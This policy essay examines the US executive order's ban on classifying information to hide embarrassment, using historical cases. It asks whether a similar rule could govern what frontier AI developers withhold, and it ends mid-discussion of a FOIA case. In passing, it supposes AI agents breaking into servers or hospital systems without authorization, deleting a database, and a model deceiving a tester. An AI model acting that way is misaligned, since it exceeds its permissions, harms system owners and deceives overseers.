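# The US classification rule as a test of what AI developers may withhold from the public

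## What does the US classification rule allow, and what does it forbid?

US classification rules forbid government officials from classifying a document because it is embarrassing, whereas a private company may usually keep such a document to itself. Classification is the formal decision that information must stay secret because its release could damage national security. Presidents have set the rules since 1940, mostly through executive orders, which are instructions to the executive branch that have the force of law but cannot override an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (2010) lists twenty such orders, counting amendments.

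A company's freedom to withhold information matters more now that a handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders would like to know what these frontier developers know about their models, such as how a model behaved in testing or what went wrong after its release. Publishing some of this information could help a thief or an attacker, while publishing the rest might only make the company look bad. The US government has a written rule for separating these two kinds of information, and whether a similar rule could bind an AI developer depends a good deal on how the rule is structured.

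### How an official makes a secret

Officials today follow the classification rules in Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which later presidents have left standing. The first Trump administration issued no new order, and neither had the Biden administration by about the end of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information*. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system from within the National Archives, still named Obama's order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. ISOO announced no replacement or amendment in its notices up to 4 November 2026.

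The power to classify something in the first place belongs only to the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials the President designates, and those to whom they delegate it in writing. All of them must take yearly training that covers how to avoid overclassification (classifying information that does not meet the test, or setting the level too high or the period too long). Anyone who skips the training without a waiver loses the power until they complete the training.

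A much larger group of employees copies, extracts or summarizes information that is already classified. These derivative classifiers carry the old markings over to the new document and need no classifying power of their own. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the last government-wide count, from 2017, of 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. Agencies' data were poor, but by these figures, an average of more than 800 derivative decisions relied on each original judgment about the damage disclosure could do.

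For an official to classify information, the government must also own it, control it, or have produced it, either directly or through someone working for it. An official ordinarily could not classify a test report that an AI company writes about its own model for its own use. An earlier order, *Executive Order 12065* (Carter, 1978), explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of private research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the product drew on secrets that the government had already shared with the researcher.

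Next comes subject matter. The information has to concern at least one of eight topics:

- military plans, weapons systems or operations
- information from foreign governments
- intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology
- foreign relations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- programs for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities
- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, infrastructure and the like, where they relate to national security
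- weapons of mass destruction

The list is broad, and a determined official could probably fit most of what a defense ministry does into it. But the information must also pass the harm test. The official must determine that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and must be able to identify or describe that damage.

Under the implementing regulation, *32 C.F.R. Part 2001*, the official need not write down the damage when deciding to classify, but must be able to defend the decision in writing if someone later challenges it or demands access. For one category, foreign government information, the order presumes that unauthorized disclosure causes damage. It leaves the meaning of "damage to the national security" largely to the official's judgment. Harper calls the phrase vague and wants Congress to have a task force define it strictly.

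A document's classification level depends on the damage its disclosure could be expected to cause. Damage makes it Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. Obama's definitions of the levels give no examples, but Nixon's *Executive Order 11652* (1972) did. It listed armed hostilities against the United States or its allies as exceptionally grave damage, and significant impairment of a program directly related to national security as serious damage.

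An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it, and one who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. But Obama added that this instruction creates no right that a court could review, so nobody can sue an official for disobeying the order by resolving every doubt in favor of secrecy.

Finally, the official must set a date or event at which the information automatically becomes public. If the official can't identify an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official may extend to twenty-five if the information's sensitivity requires it. The official can exceed those limits at the outset for two kinds of information: the identity of a confidential human source, and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Even so, the order provides that "No information may remain classified indefinitely", a principle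 the Federation of American Scientists counted among the order's outstanding features.

The official who classifies a document must mark on it the classification level, who made the decision, when the classification lapses, and a concise reason that cites at least the topic. The agency must also show which portions are classified and which are not, so that one dangerous paragraph does not keep the harmless pages around it secret.

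### The harm test and the purpose ban

Everything so far concerns consequences and procedure. Section 1.7(a) of the order is about why the official acts. It forbids anyone to classify information, keep it classified or fail to declassify it in order to do any of four things:

1. hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes in administration
2. spare anyone embarrassment, whether a person, an organization or an agency
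3. hold back competition
4. block or slow the release of information that national security gives no reason to protect

This is the purpose ban. It is separate from the harm test, though people often confuse the two. Many documents are both dangerous and embarrassing, so the order doesn't divide documents into one kind or the other.

Suppose a navy laboratory finds that a ship's radar loses sight of small drones in heavy rain, and that the flaw reached the fleet because a manager skipped a trial to save money. An official may classify the description of the flaw to keep an enemy from exploiting it, even though the finding also humiliates the navy, because the ban depends on the official's purpose, as the words "in order to" show. Now suppose the official also classifies a separate memo about the skipped trial, which reveals nothing about the radar, to spare the manager a hearing in Congress.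 That breaks the rule because the memo fails the harm test and because the motive is forbidden.

The case is harder if the official classifies the description of the flaw, which is dangerous to publish, solely to avoid the hearing. The classification passes the harm test but violates the purpose ban, so it is improper on the plain words of the order ("In no case"). Yet publishing the flaw would still help the enemy, and a colleague with proper motives could classify the same page the next day. The ban can therefore justify disciplining the official, but it is a poor reason to release the document.

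This suggests that the ban adds less to the harm test than it first appears to. If information is harmless, the harm test already keeps it public whatever the official's motive, and the fourth forbidden purpose comes close to restating that. Nor does a bad motive make harmful information safe to release. The ban does limit the kinds of damage that an official may count. Without it, someone could argue that embarrassment is itself damage to national security because it weakens an agency. The ban makes that argument hard to make openly, but not impossible, since a cable full of rude remarks about an ally embarrasses its author and may also do real harm to relations with the ally.

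The two requirements also call for different evidence. A reviewer can test a claim of harm by reading the document and asking what an adversary would do with it. But the document rarely shows why an official classified it, and an official who wants to hide a blunder can nearly always give a security reason too.

### Where the ban came from

Older rules allowed something close to what the ban now forbids. The CIA's *Army Regulation 380-5* (1971) reproduces the Army's rules of June 1941. Under those rules, an officer could mark a document Confidential if its disclosure would not endanger national security but "might be prejudicial to the interest or prestige" of the United States, a government activity or an individual.

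Complaints about overclassification date back to at least 1942. Quist's history of the system, *Security Classification of Information*, quotes a wartime memorandum from that year saying that departments were classifying documents that were "in no sense secret or confidential". The accompanying regulation told agencies to avoid overclassification, and Truman's order of 1951 told them to use the lowest level that gave proper protection. These instructions addressed how much officials classified, but not their reasons for classifying it.

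In March 1972, Nixon issued the first executive order that banned classifying information for certain purposes. It barred officials from using classification to hide inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person or department, or to restrain "competition or independent initiative". In 1978, Carter added hiding violations of law to the list and extended the embarrassment clause from departments to organizations and agencies generally. Carter (1978) put the idea more plainly than any of the orders do in *Statement on Issuing Executive Order 12065 Concerning National Security Information*, where he said officials should use classification "never to cover up mistakes or improper activities".

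Carter tightened the harm test at the same time. The expected damage now had to be "identifiable", and reasonable doubt counted against secrecy. Senior officials could release information that still met the test if the public interest in releasing it outweighed the likely damage. According to Quist, no earlier executive order had explicitly balanced the two.

Reagan's order of 1982 then loosened the harm test but kept every purpose for which Carter's order had forbidden classification. The expected damage no longer had to be "identifiable". If there was reasonable doubt about whether information should be classified, employees had to protect it as though it were classified until an official with the power to classify decided, within thirty days. Reagan wanted more secrecy, but he may have left the ban alone because the principle had become too respectable to attack, or because the ban wasn't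 stopping anyone from classifying what they wanted to.

Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1995, and *Executive Order 13292* (Bush, 2003) amended Clinton's. The 2009 order requires an official to be able to identify or describe the damage, and it forbids classification when there is significant doubt about the need for it, as Carter's did. Its purpose ban also covers keeping information classified, while Reagan's covered only the act of classifying. An official who finds that an old secret has become harmless, but keeps it classified because the contents are embarrassing, now breaks the rule.

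### The nuclear rule

Nuclear weapons information is the main body of government secrets that does not rest on executive orders. Congress put it under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and officials class it as Restricted Data or, for certain information that they have moved out of that category, Formerly Restricted Data. The regulation for these has its own purpose ban, at 10 CFR 1045.13. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* repeats Obama's four purposes almost word for word, with nonproliferation added to national security as a legitimate reason for secrecy, and then goes on to two more. Officials may not use an improper level in order to restrict a document unduly. And they may not classify in order to hold back information "bearing solely on the physical environment or public or worker health and safety". (This copy of the regulation is undated, and the Department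 of Energy may have reworded or renumbered the section since.)

Obama's list has no counterpart to that last item. The other prohibitions concern the official's purpose, but this one also covers a subject that people near a plant, or working inside it, have their own reasons to know about. For example, it would apply to a finding that a weapons plant has polluted a river. The word "solely" narrows the clause a great deal, though. If the pollution measurements would also let a reader work out how much plutonium the plant makes, the clause doesn't cover them, because they bear on more than the environment.

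### What frontier developers keep back

A company has no stamp and no official list of topics. It can also give information to a regulator that may keep it confidential while telling the public nothing, so regulator disclosure and public disclosure are separate questions. What frontier developers withhold falls roughly under these headings:

- Model and training details. These include a model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training, which anyone would need in order to run a copy), its size and design, and the data and methods behind it. Companies protect much of this as trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.
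- Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or limit what it can do. A filter that blocks questions about making pathogens is one example.
- Security measures, which protect the company's computers and the weights on them from theft or tampering.
- Test results, from the developer's own staff or from external evaluators, the outside organizations that examine its models or its safety claims. Developers publish some of these with redactions, passages that they remove before publication. A redaction is material if what it hides bears on whether the document's conclusion is right.
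- Incidents. In a misalignment incident an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, whether or not damage follows. In a security incident someone or something gains access to computer systems or data, or changes them, without authorization. An AI agent that breaks into a server nobody told it to touch has caused both at once.

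## Has the rule stopped the US government from hiding embarrassment?

The purpose ban has not reliably stopped officials from keeping embarrassing information secret, although it has given outsiders a good basis for objecting. The ban dates from 1972, so only later cases can show whether it works, though earlier ones can show what problem it addressed.

### Two secrets from before the ban

On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood Jr. of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had just taken over the wartime bomb project, wrote to an official at Oak Ridge about medical experiments on humans. He wanted no document released that referred to such experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Staff were to mark documents on this work Secret, including three already submitted for declassification, and check whether copies had reached the Department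 of Commerce. The memo, which a blog transcribed in full as *U.S. AEC document* (2012), contains no reference to an enemy, a weapon or national security.

Some of the experiments behind this policy were injections of plutonium into hospital patients. In the 1990s a presidential committee, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, reconstructed the story from the Commission's files. Its *The AEC's Reaction* follows one report, on two people whom doctors in Chicago had injected. In December 1946 a senior doctor from the bomb project recommended declassifying the report because it revealed only what the current guide allowed. Two months later a declassification officer refused, writing that the experimenters and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit" unless the experimenters had the right consent papers.

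In July 1947, the heads of two divisions at Argonne National Laboratory advised that releasing the reports would not harm the national interest, but the Commission again refused to release them. Doctors later compiled a fuller report on the injections, and its data became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures. The public could not get that report until 1971.

These files are unusually clear about motive because officials wrote down their reasons for secrecy. They had little reason not to, since no executive order yet forbade classifying information for such reasons, and the Army's wartime rules had openly protected the government's prestige. But according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*, the Commission's officials were already telling the public that they limited secrecy to national security.

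The other early case is less clear. On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, claiming what lawyers now call the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would endanger national security. The trial judge asked to see the report to decide whether it contained any secrets. When the government refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as established and ruled for the widows.

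The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without looking at the report, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in its account of a book on the case. The widows then settled for 75 percent of what the trial judge had awarded them.

In 2000, one engineer's daughter learned online that the government had declassified old accident files, and she ordered the ones on this crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the files mentioned secret electronic gear without giving details, and otherwise described the negligence that caused the crash. The families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force's sworn statements had been false. Government lawyers answered that papers that look trivial today may have been sensitive fifty years ago, the Reporters Committee reported at the time.

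The families lost. In *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) wrote for a federal appeals court that they had to prove fraud on the court, which requires the most egregious misconduct. Because the alleged fraud was perjury, they also had to show that the Air Force's statements had no truthful reading. The Secretary of the Air Force had objected to revealing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". If "its" referred to the bomber and not just to the electronic equipment, the objection covered how a B-29 worked, which an accident report would naturally discuss. Aldisert found this reading more logical and noted that the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s.

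That clears the Air Force of fraud, but the court did not decide whether the report held anything worth protecting. In a footnote, Aldisert listed three details that might have been sensitive: the name of the electronics squadron, the need for a plane that could drop bombs, and the need for one that could fly at 20,000 feet or above. He added that a court could hardly determine, half a century later, what would have interested a Soviet spy. A judge who had read the report at the time could perhaps have struck out those details and given the widows the rest.

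### Abu Ghraib and a badly filled-in form

In early 2004, Major General Antonio Taguba completed an Army report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison that US forces ran in Iraq. The report was marked "Secret / No Foreign Dissemination", and the public learned of its contents through a leak. One of the paragraphs marked Secret described "numerous incidents of sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses", a statement that seems to have been of no use to an enemy except as propaganda.

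Reporters asked about the marking at a Pentagon briefing on 4 May (Department of Defense, *Defense Department Operational Update Briefing*, 2004). General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he did not know specifically why the report was secret. He suggested that some of its hundreds of pages might be classified, in which case the whole document would take the highest marking of any part. He also denied any attempt to hide the abuse, saying the military had announced at once that it thought it had a problem. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said, "you'd have to ask the classifier."

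Two days later Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists did more or less that. He sent a complaint to ISOO, the office that supervises classification, quoting both the paragraph and the ban on concealing violations of law. ISOO's director, William Leonard, took it up the same day. In October, Leonard (2004) replied that the Pentagon had declassified most of the report's classified text, including the passage Aftergood had quoted. He praised the Pentagon's new training and oversight but made no finding about why anyone had classified the passage.

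The Pentagon's director of security told Aftergood's newsletter, Secrecy News, that the overclassification "was not done with malfeasance" and blamed the pace of operations and a lack of training and oversight (*Pentagon Acknowledges, Combats Overclassification*, 2004). That may well be true. Another Pentagon official testified that some of the information was classified in one part of the report and unclassified in another, which looks more like carelessness than a plan. But a classification stamp doesn't show whether an official was careless or hiding something, and nobody with the power to investigate published a finding on which it was. The ban also didn't bring the abuse to light. The leaked report had been public for months by the time the Pentagon declassified the text in response to a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union.

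*Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* arose from a clerical mistake. In November 2004, an FBI agent filling in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, ticked the boxes the wrong way round, which put her on the no-fly list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport the following January. She sued, and for years government lawyers resisted revealing whether she was on a watch list, or why. They relied on the state secrets privilege and on separate protections for unclassified security and law-enforcement information.

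The purpose ban covers classification, not privilege claims in court, but in 2009 the Justice Department adopted nearly the same wording for state secrets claims. It promised not to defend a claim made to conceal administrative error or prevent embarrassment. In April 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder assured the court that his claim in Ibrahim's case followed that policy. Judge William Alsup held a trial that December, much of it closed to the public. In his January 2014 findings, he traced Ibrahim's listing to the agent's mistake and ordered the government to correct its records.

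Alsup found that the agent first learned of his error when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath in 2013, months after Holder had given his assurance. That makes it harder to call this a cover-up, and Holder may have signed in good faith. In 2019, in a dispute over legal fees, a larger panel of appeals judges told the trial court to look again at whether the government had litigated in bad faith. Either way, secrecy helped the error survive for more than eight years. If no one meant to hide it, a rule against secrecy for that purpose did not prohibit what happened.

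### Why the ban is hard to enforce

An official who wrote Haywood's memo today would be admitting to breaking the rule, so officials with his motives now have good reason not to write them down, which leaves only their word as evidence. At a House hearing in August 2004, a congressman asked Carol Haave, the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for security, whether she had ever helped keep anything classified to protect the administration from embarrassment. "Sir, I have not," she answered, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Too Many Secrets* (2005). Nobody could check that answer. Leonard could more easily assess a claim of harm. After looking at a classified paragraph from a working-group report, he said it was "difficult to see" how the information could damage national security, The Washington Times (2004) reported.

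Motives can also be mixed. Christopher Shays, the Republican who chaired the hearing, described a classified study from around 1991 that found 40 percent of the military's chemical masks leaked. That information would have been useful both to an enemy with chemical weapons and to the soldiers wearing the masks. The Army disputed the finding, and by Shays's account the argument went on for six years while he was unable to speak about it. An Army official could have wanted to protect both the troops and the Army's reputation, and perhaps could not have said which mattered more.

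The organization with the most to lose from disclosure often decides whether disclosure would do harm. Two Democrats at the hearing complained about the Pentagon's handling of a report by its chief weapons tester on the planned missile defense system. The tester had discussed the report's contents in public testimony, but they said the Pentagon withheld it from Congress for eight months and later classified all fifty of its recommendations. When one of them asked who had the final word on classification in the missile defense program, Haave said that, as far as she knew, the Missile Defense Agency did.

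Someone who disagrees can go to court, but judges seldom second-guess the government about secrecy. Leonard told the House Committee on Government Reform that courts deferred to the executive branch "almost without exception". An interagency appeals panel was more willing to overrule agencies, but it mostly served historians. Courts deferred in criminal cases too. Hathaway's *Secrecy's End* (2021) found that no court had examined whether a classification marking was justified in a prosecution under the Espionage Act, the main law against leaking defense secrets. Aldisert's argument for deference in *Herring* is reasonable, because a judge can't easily tell which dull detail completes a picture for a foreign intelligence service. But the argument applies to almost any document, so it protects weak claims of harm as well as strong ones.

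The penalties also favor secrecy. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that officials who shared information risked criminal, civil and administrative sanctions, with few rewards for doing so, while no one had to bear the long-term consequences of overclassifying. According to the First Amendment Coalition's *Federal secrecy*, Leonard said after leaving ISOO that in 34 years in government he had often seen people classify documents needlessly and had never seen anyone punished for it. An official who is unsure whether to classify a paragraph will therefore tend to classify it, even with nothing to hide.

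### How much do officials overclassify?

Nobody knows whether the rule has stopped the government from hiding embarrassment, and the best-known figure for needless secrecy has a weak basis. Shays opened the 2004 hearing by noting that estimates ranged from 10 to 90 percent, and he later pressed each witness to choose a figure. Aftergood declined because he had little access to classified documents. Haave first said she didn't know, then agreed that overclassification was extensive but said it wasn't done to hide anything. When pressed again, she said, "How about if I say 50/50?"

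Leonard's estimate was above half, but he was counting information that "may meet the criteria for classification" and that he thought the government should release anyway, because secrecy did more harm than good. This differs from information that fails the harm test. Haave's figure included documents that deserved some protection but were classified at too high a level, according to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. So neither estimate means that half of all secrets should be public. The range has not narrowed much since. Hathaway quotes a committee chairman who in 2016 put the share of wrongly labeled material at 50 to 90 percent.

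GAO auditors read 111 recently classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense and questioned the classification of 29 (26 percent). Three of the offices replied about 17 of the 29. In 13 of those 17, the auditors had doubted that all the information marked Confidential or Secret needed to be classified. The offices conceded that the information was unclassified in five of the 13 and should be downgraded from Secret to Confidential in a sixth. The auditors warned that their results could not be generalized to the whole Pentagon.

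A better sample would be hard to draw, because nobody knows how many classified documents exist. Even the yearly counts of new ones were unreliable. The National Security Agency's count fell from 12.5 million decisions in fiscal year 2002 to seven decisions in fiscal year 2003, and officials explained that the agency had stopped counting emails.

None of these figures measures how often officials classify something to avoid embarrassment. Much overclassification has no real motive. Shays mentioned classified information about a former dictator's taste in cocktails and a joke plot against Santa Claus. Michael Hayden, who ran the National Security Agency and later the CIA, recalled an email marked Top Secret that wished him a merry Christmas. Such cases still matter for the ban, because where officials routinely classify harmless documents by reflex, one who classifies a damaging document on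 purpose can claim to have done it by reflex too. The Pentagon gave that excuse for the Taguba report.

### Signs that the rule does some good

The record above overrepresents cases where the rule failed. If an official wants to classify an embarrassing memo but remembers the rule and leaves it unclassified, nobody writes a complaint. Such cases could be common or rare, and we couldn't find out which by studying scandals.

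Officials have still shown some restraint. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found very few cases after about 1950 in which officials had classified the existence of radiation research on people. The ban came two decades later, so it can't explain most of that change. But presidential orders restricted classification to national security from 1951, and the change suggests that officials do respond to stated limits. The committee also found that officials got around the limits by telling people working on defense-related medical research to keep certain information from the press, while acknowledging that it was not classified.

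The ban itself deserves some credit in the Taguba affair. Aftergood could cite a written prohibition instead of merely arguing that the secrecy was wrong, and the supervising office acted on it. Secrecy News reported that in September 2004 Rumsfeld sent every military command a memo that repeated most of the forbidden purposes and called for corrective action in the units that produced records on detainees. Support from an agency's head also helps. Aftergood told the House hearing that openness had flourished under agency heads who made it a priority. His main example was Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's Energy Secretary, who pushed declassification over her department's resistance.

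Hathaway, a Yale law professor and former Pentagon lawyer, argues that security officials have a selfish reason to want less secrecy, because the trade-off people usually assume between democratic openness and security is mostly illusory. More than 4.2 million Americans held security clearances in 2019, and they probably can't all be expected to keep tens of millions of new classified documents safe each year. Excess secrecy draws attention away from the secrets that need protecting and makes people careless with classification markings they no longer believe. It also prevents officials from sharing what they know, even with colleagues, which leads to worse decisions. Hathaway considers this perhaps the greatest harm.

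Her argument is persuasive about volume but less so about embarrassment, because hiding one humiliating document does national security little harm and may save a career. Her own example is a set of overseas troop counts that the Pentagon had routinely published and then classified in 2017. That secrecy plausibly helped the Trump administration, though it may have done nothing for security. A lawsuit eventually forced the release of the counts, which showed that the administration had not cut troops in Iraq until the very end of its term and had not fully left Syria, despite its promises.

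### What to expect from a copy of the rule

An institution that borrowed this rule should expect its reviewers to rely mainly on the harm test, since they could seldom prove a motive. If accused of hiding a mistake, the institution would probably blame haste or poor training, sometimes correctly. The ban on hiding embarrassment would be most useful to an outsider who already had the document, as Aftergood did, and least useful to people like the widows, who could not see the report they needed.

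The effect of a similar rule for AI developers would depend heavily on who reads the material and judges the harm. In all four cases, the body whose conduct was in question, or a colleague in the same government, made the first judgment about harm, and in *Reynolds* the courts accepted that judgment without reading the documents. A rule that left the decision with the developer would probably repeat this pattern. If it punished staff for revealing too much but never for withholding too much, it would also produce a great deal of needless secrecy, even without bad intent. And if it covered only formally marked information, people would keep some of the embarrassing material in unmarked files or informally ask others to keep quiet about it.

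## Does a rule made for governments fit a private company?

The classification rule fits a private company only in part. Under the rule, embarrassment does not count as damage, and this principle carries over fairly well because an American court made much the same distinction for companies in 1983. The rule's presumption that information should be public unless someone can justify keeping it secret fits less well, because companies normally presume the opposite. If the order's ban on secrecy that restrains competition were copied word for word, it would more or less abolish trade secrets.

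The case for borrowing the rule is an argument by analogy, and it rests on three premises:

1. Anyone who holds power over the public owes the public an account of how they use it.
2. Secrecy gets in the way of that account, so anyone who keeps a secret needs a reason.
3. Avoiding embarrassment is not a good enough reason, because the risk of embarrassment is part of what keeps powerful people honest.

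If frontier developers hold power over the public, they too need a better reason for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment. Few people would dispute the argument's three premises for a government, but all three must be adapted before they apply to a company.

### What does a company owe the public?

Officials act with the public's money and authority, and citizens can't easily switch to another government. A company paid for its files and owns them, and a customer who distrusts it can usually leave. A bakery chain that has a bad year owes its shareholders an explanation, but hardly owes one to the general public.

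Someone who has never used a chatbot can't opt out of the risk that a stranger will use one to make a pathogen, or that an AI agent will break into the local hospital's computers. In this respect, a developer holds power over people who never agreed to it, so it owes them an account of the risks it imposes on them, but not of its salaries, customer list or abandoned products. A government owes the public a much broader account, so a version of the rule for developers would have to be narrower.

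The law also requires an official to have a reason to classify information, but it usually lets a company stay silent without one. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had kept quiet about a coming limit on sulfur in fuel oil, which threatened its storage business. The Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main securities rule against misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A developer that promotes its safety tests to investors but omits the failures therefore takes a legal risk that it would avoid by saying nothing about the tests.

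Congress has often overridden this default for dangerous products, and recent AI disclosure laws do so for some developers. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the government, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may have to pay for disclosing them if it had promised not to. A company that handed over data when the law already allowed disclosure had no such claim. So a legislature can probably require a dangerous business to disclose information if it announces the requirement in advance.

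### Can the law make a company speak?

A President who limits what officials may classify is giving instructions about the government's own papers, but a law limiting what a company may withhold compels a private party to speak. The First Amendment protects companies from some compelled statements. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has let states require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, but courts are more suspicious of demands that go further. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that the owner of the social network X would probably succeed in challenging the parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

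The date of an incident, the model involved and what the model did are facts, but whether the incident makes the model dangerous is a judgment, and a company might reasonably object to having to call its own model dangerous. A law that required developers to disclose only facts would have a much better chance in court. But facts and judgments are hard to separate in a misalignment incident. Engineers can agree that an agent deleted a database and still disagree about whether it acted against anyone's intentions. A developer that adopted the rule voluntarily would avoid the constitutional problem, though it could also drop the rule when it became inconvenient.

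### What developers say about themselves

Frontier developers have made it harder to treat them as ordinary companies. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, and they ask everyone else to rely on tests they ran or commissioned. They also give public safety as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI left the model's size and training methods out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

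Hathaway cites the formula for Coca-Cola as a secret that a business has kept well without a classification system. But Coca-Cola doesn't claim that publishing the formula would arm a foreign power. An AI developer that makes this kind of claim is using the government's reason for secrecy, so it seems fair to ask the developer to accept the limits the government puts on that reason.

Companies are often right to claim that disclosure could harm national security. Hathaway argues that the government worries too much about classified files and too little about unclassified information in private hands. She cites Chinese hackers who stole hundreds of gigabytes of data from companies in fields including aviation, satellites and communications. Disclosing certain information about an AI model could also do real damage to national security, so it would make sense to apply a harm test to AI developers.

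Still, an argument from consistency applies only to companies that talk about danger, so a developer could avoid it by staying silent. The duty therefore has to rest on the danger itself. The developers' warnings are evidence of that danger, and developers who gave those warnings would find it awkward to dispute them.

### How much secrecy does security need?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for heavy secrecy in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. In a chapter on locking down the labs, he argues that the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything a human expert can, will become the United States' most important defense secrets. He says companies were protecting them about as well as a random startup would.

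Aschenbrenner wants to protect a model's weights, which would give a thief the finished model without the years of work. He also wants to protect what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs behind the next generation of models. He estimated that stealing these secrets could help China as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

In his view, defending them against the most capable spy agencies would take the government's help. Data centers would have no connection to outside networks. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. He presents this as a safety measure too, because a lead of one or two years over China would leave time to make AI safe, whereas a lead of a month or two would mean a breakneck race.

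The two assets Aschenbrenner wants guarded, model weights and algorithms, don't include accounts of accidents or failed tests. A developer could guard both as closely as he wants and still publish the fact that its model had deceived a tester. Aschenbrenner also thinks that companies protect the dangerous material too little, because a security measure that slows one company by ten percent makes it lose ground to its rivals. If he is right, what a developer chooses to keep secret is a poor guide to what is dangerous to publish.

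Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length against excessive government secrecy, takes a similar position in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He proposes a new classification system that would treat the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets, and he compares AI labs to private nuclear facilities. But the nuclear regulation also forbids officials to classify information that bears solely on public health and safety, so the comparison supports some openness too. If Congress brought developers' secrets into a classification system, it could also apply the purpose ban to them.

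Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, argued in 2025 against building AGI in secret. He thinks secrecy makes it more likely that people lose control of the system, because only a handful of insiders could notice what was wrong with it. Secrecy could also leave a very small group with enormous power. Kokotajlo used to worry that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he came to believe they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He cites the precedent of the wartime atomic bomb project, which he says stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

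Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their most important internal measurements and let employees talk about how the company uses its own models. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models the company is still using internally. An obvious objection is that this would help competitors by pointing them toward the right research and helping them raise money. That explains why no company would go first. The objection is weaker against a rule that bound every American developer, though a closer race among them might leave each with less to spend on safety.

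The two men disagree partly about whether the secrets can be kept. If foreign spies will get them anyway, secrecy mostly keeps information from the public. Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets can be protected, since perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a breakthrough. Their proposals overlap more than their tone suggests, because a company can disclose that a model now does most of its research without revealing how it trained the model. They conflict more over access, since ten thousand outside researchers would fit badly with Aschenbrenner's sealed rooms.

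AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) accepts that developers need to protect their unreleased models from theft, but recommends that the US government require more transparency about those models and how companies use them internally. If a model speeds up a company's own research, the company has a strong commercial reason to keep it from competitors. So the most capable systems may be the ones outsiders know least about, even if no one is trying to hide an embarrassment.

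### Why the competition clause can't be copied

The order's ban on classifying information to "restrain competition" makes sense for a government, which has no rivals in the market. Without it, an official could classify the test results of a cheap new radio to protect the contractor that makes a more expensive one.

A company keeps trade secrets so that its competitors can't use them. Hathaway cites a 2000 survey, which found that American firms relied more on secrecy and on being first than on patents. A patent gives the inventor a temporary monopoly but requires the inventor to explain the invention publicly, and rivals can then work around it. The public also gains something from corporate secrecy, since a firm that had to give away every discovery would have less reason to pay for the next one. A clause that forbade all secrecy meant to hold back competitors would remove a company's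 main lawful reason for keeping secrets.

Dropping the clause would cause a different problem. Suppose a developer's model fails a test of whether it will refuse to help build a bomb. The developer could say that publishing the result would send customers to a rival, and it might well be right. But that loss would result only from embarrassment, so a harm test that counted it would leave the purpose ban with no effect. The harm test needs to separate the damage rivals do by using information from the damage that follows when customers learn it.

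### What courts count as harm to a company

Courts have had to make that separation under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies have given the government. In 1979, a consumer group asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for safety data, including several thousand reports of adverse reactions, on lenses that surgeons implant in the eye after removing cataracts. The manufacturers, who had been required to submit such data, argued that rivals would benefit from their expensive research for free.

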